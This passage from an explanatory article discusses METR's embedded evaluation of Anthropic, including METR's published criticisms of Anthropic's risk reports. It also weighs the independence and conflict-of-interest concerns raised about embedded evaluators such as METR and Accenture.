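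METR has nevertheless criticised companies that gave it access. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the staff survey it cited was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These findings are good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but they don't show what it would do if a company threatened to end its access.

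The embedded team has better terms than METR had before. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the important fact that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily.

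Mother Jones found that the arrangement fell far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. One co-author of the November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

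Commercial firms have a different conflict of interest. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Excluding firms that do would leave few candidates, at least for now. METR, for example, struggles to hire enough researchers, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes.
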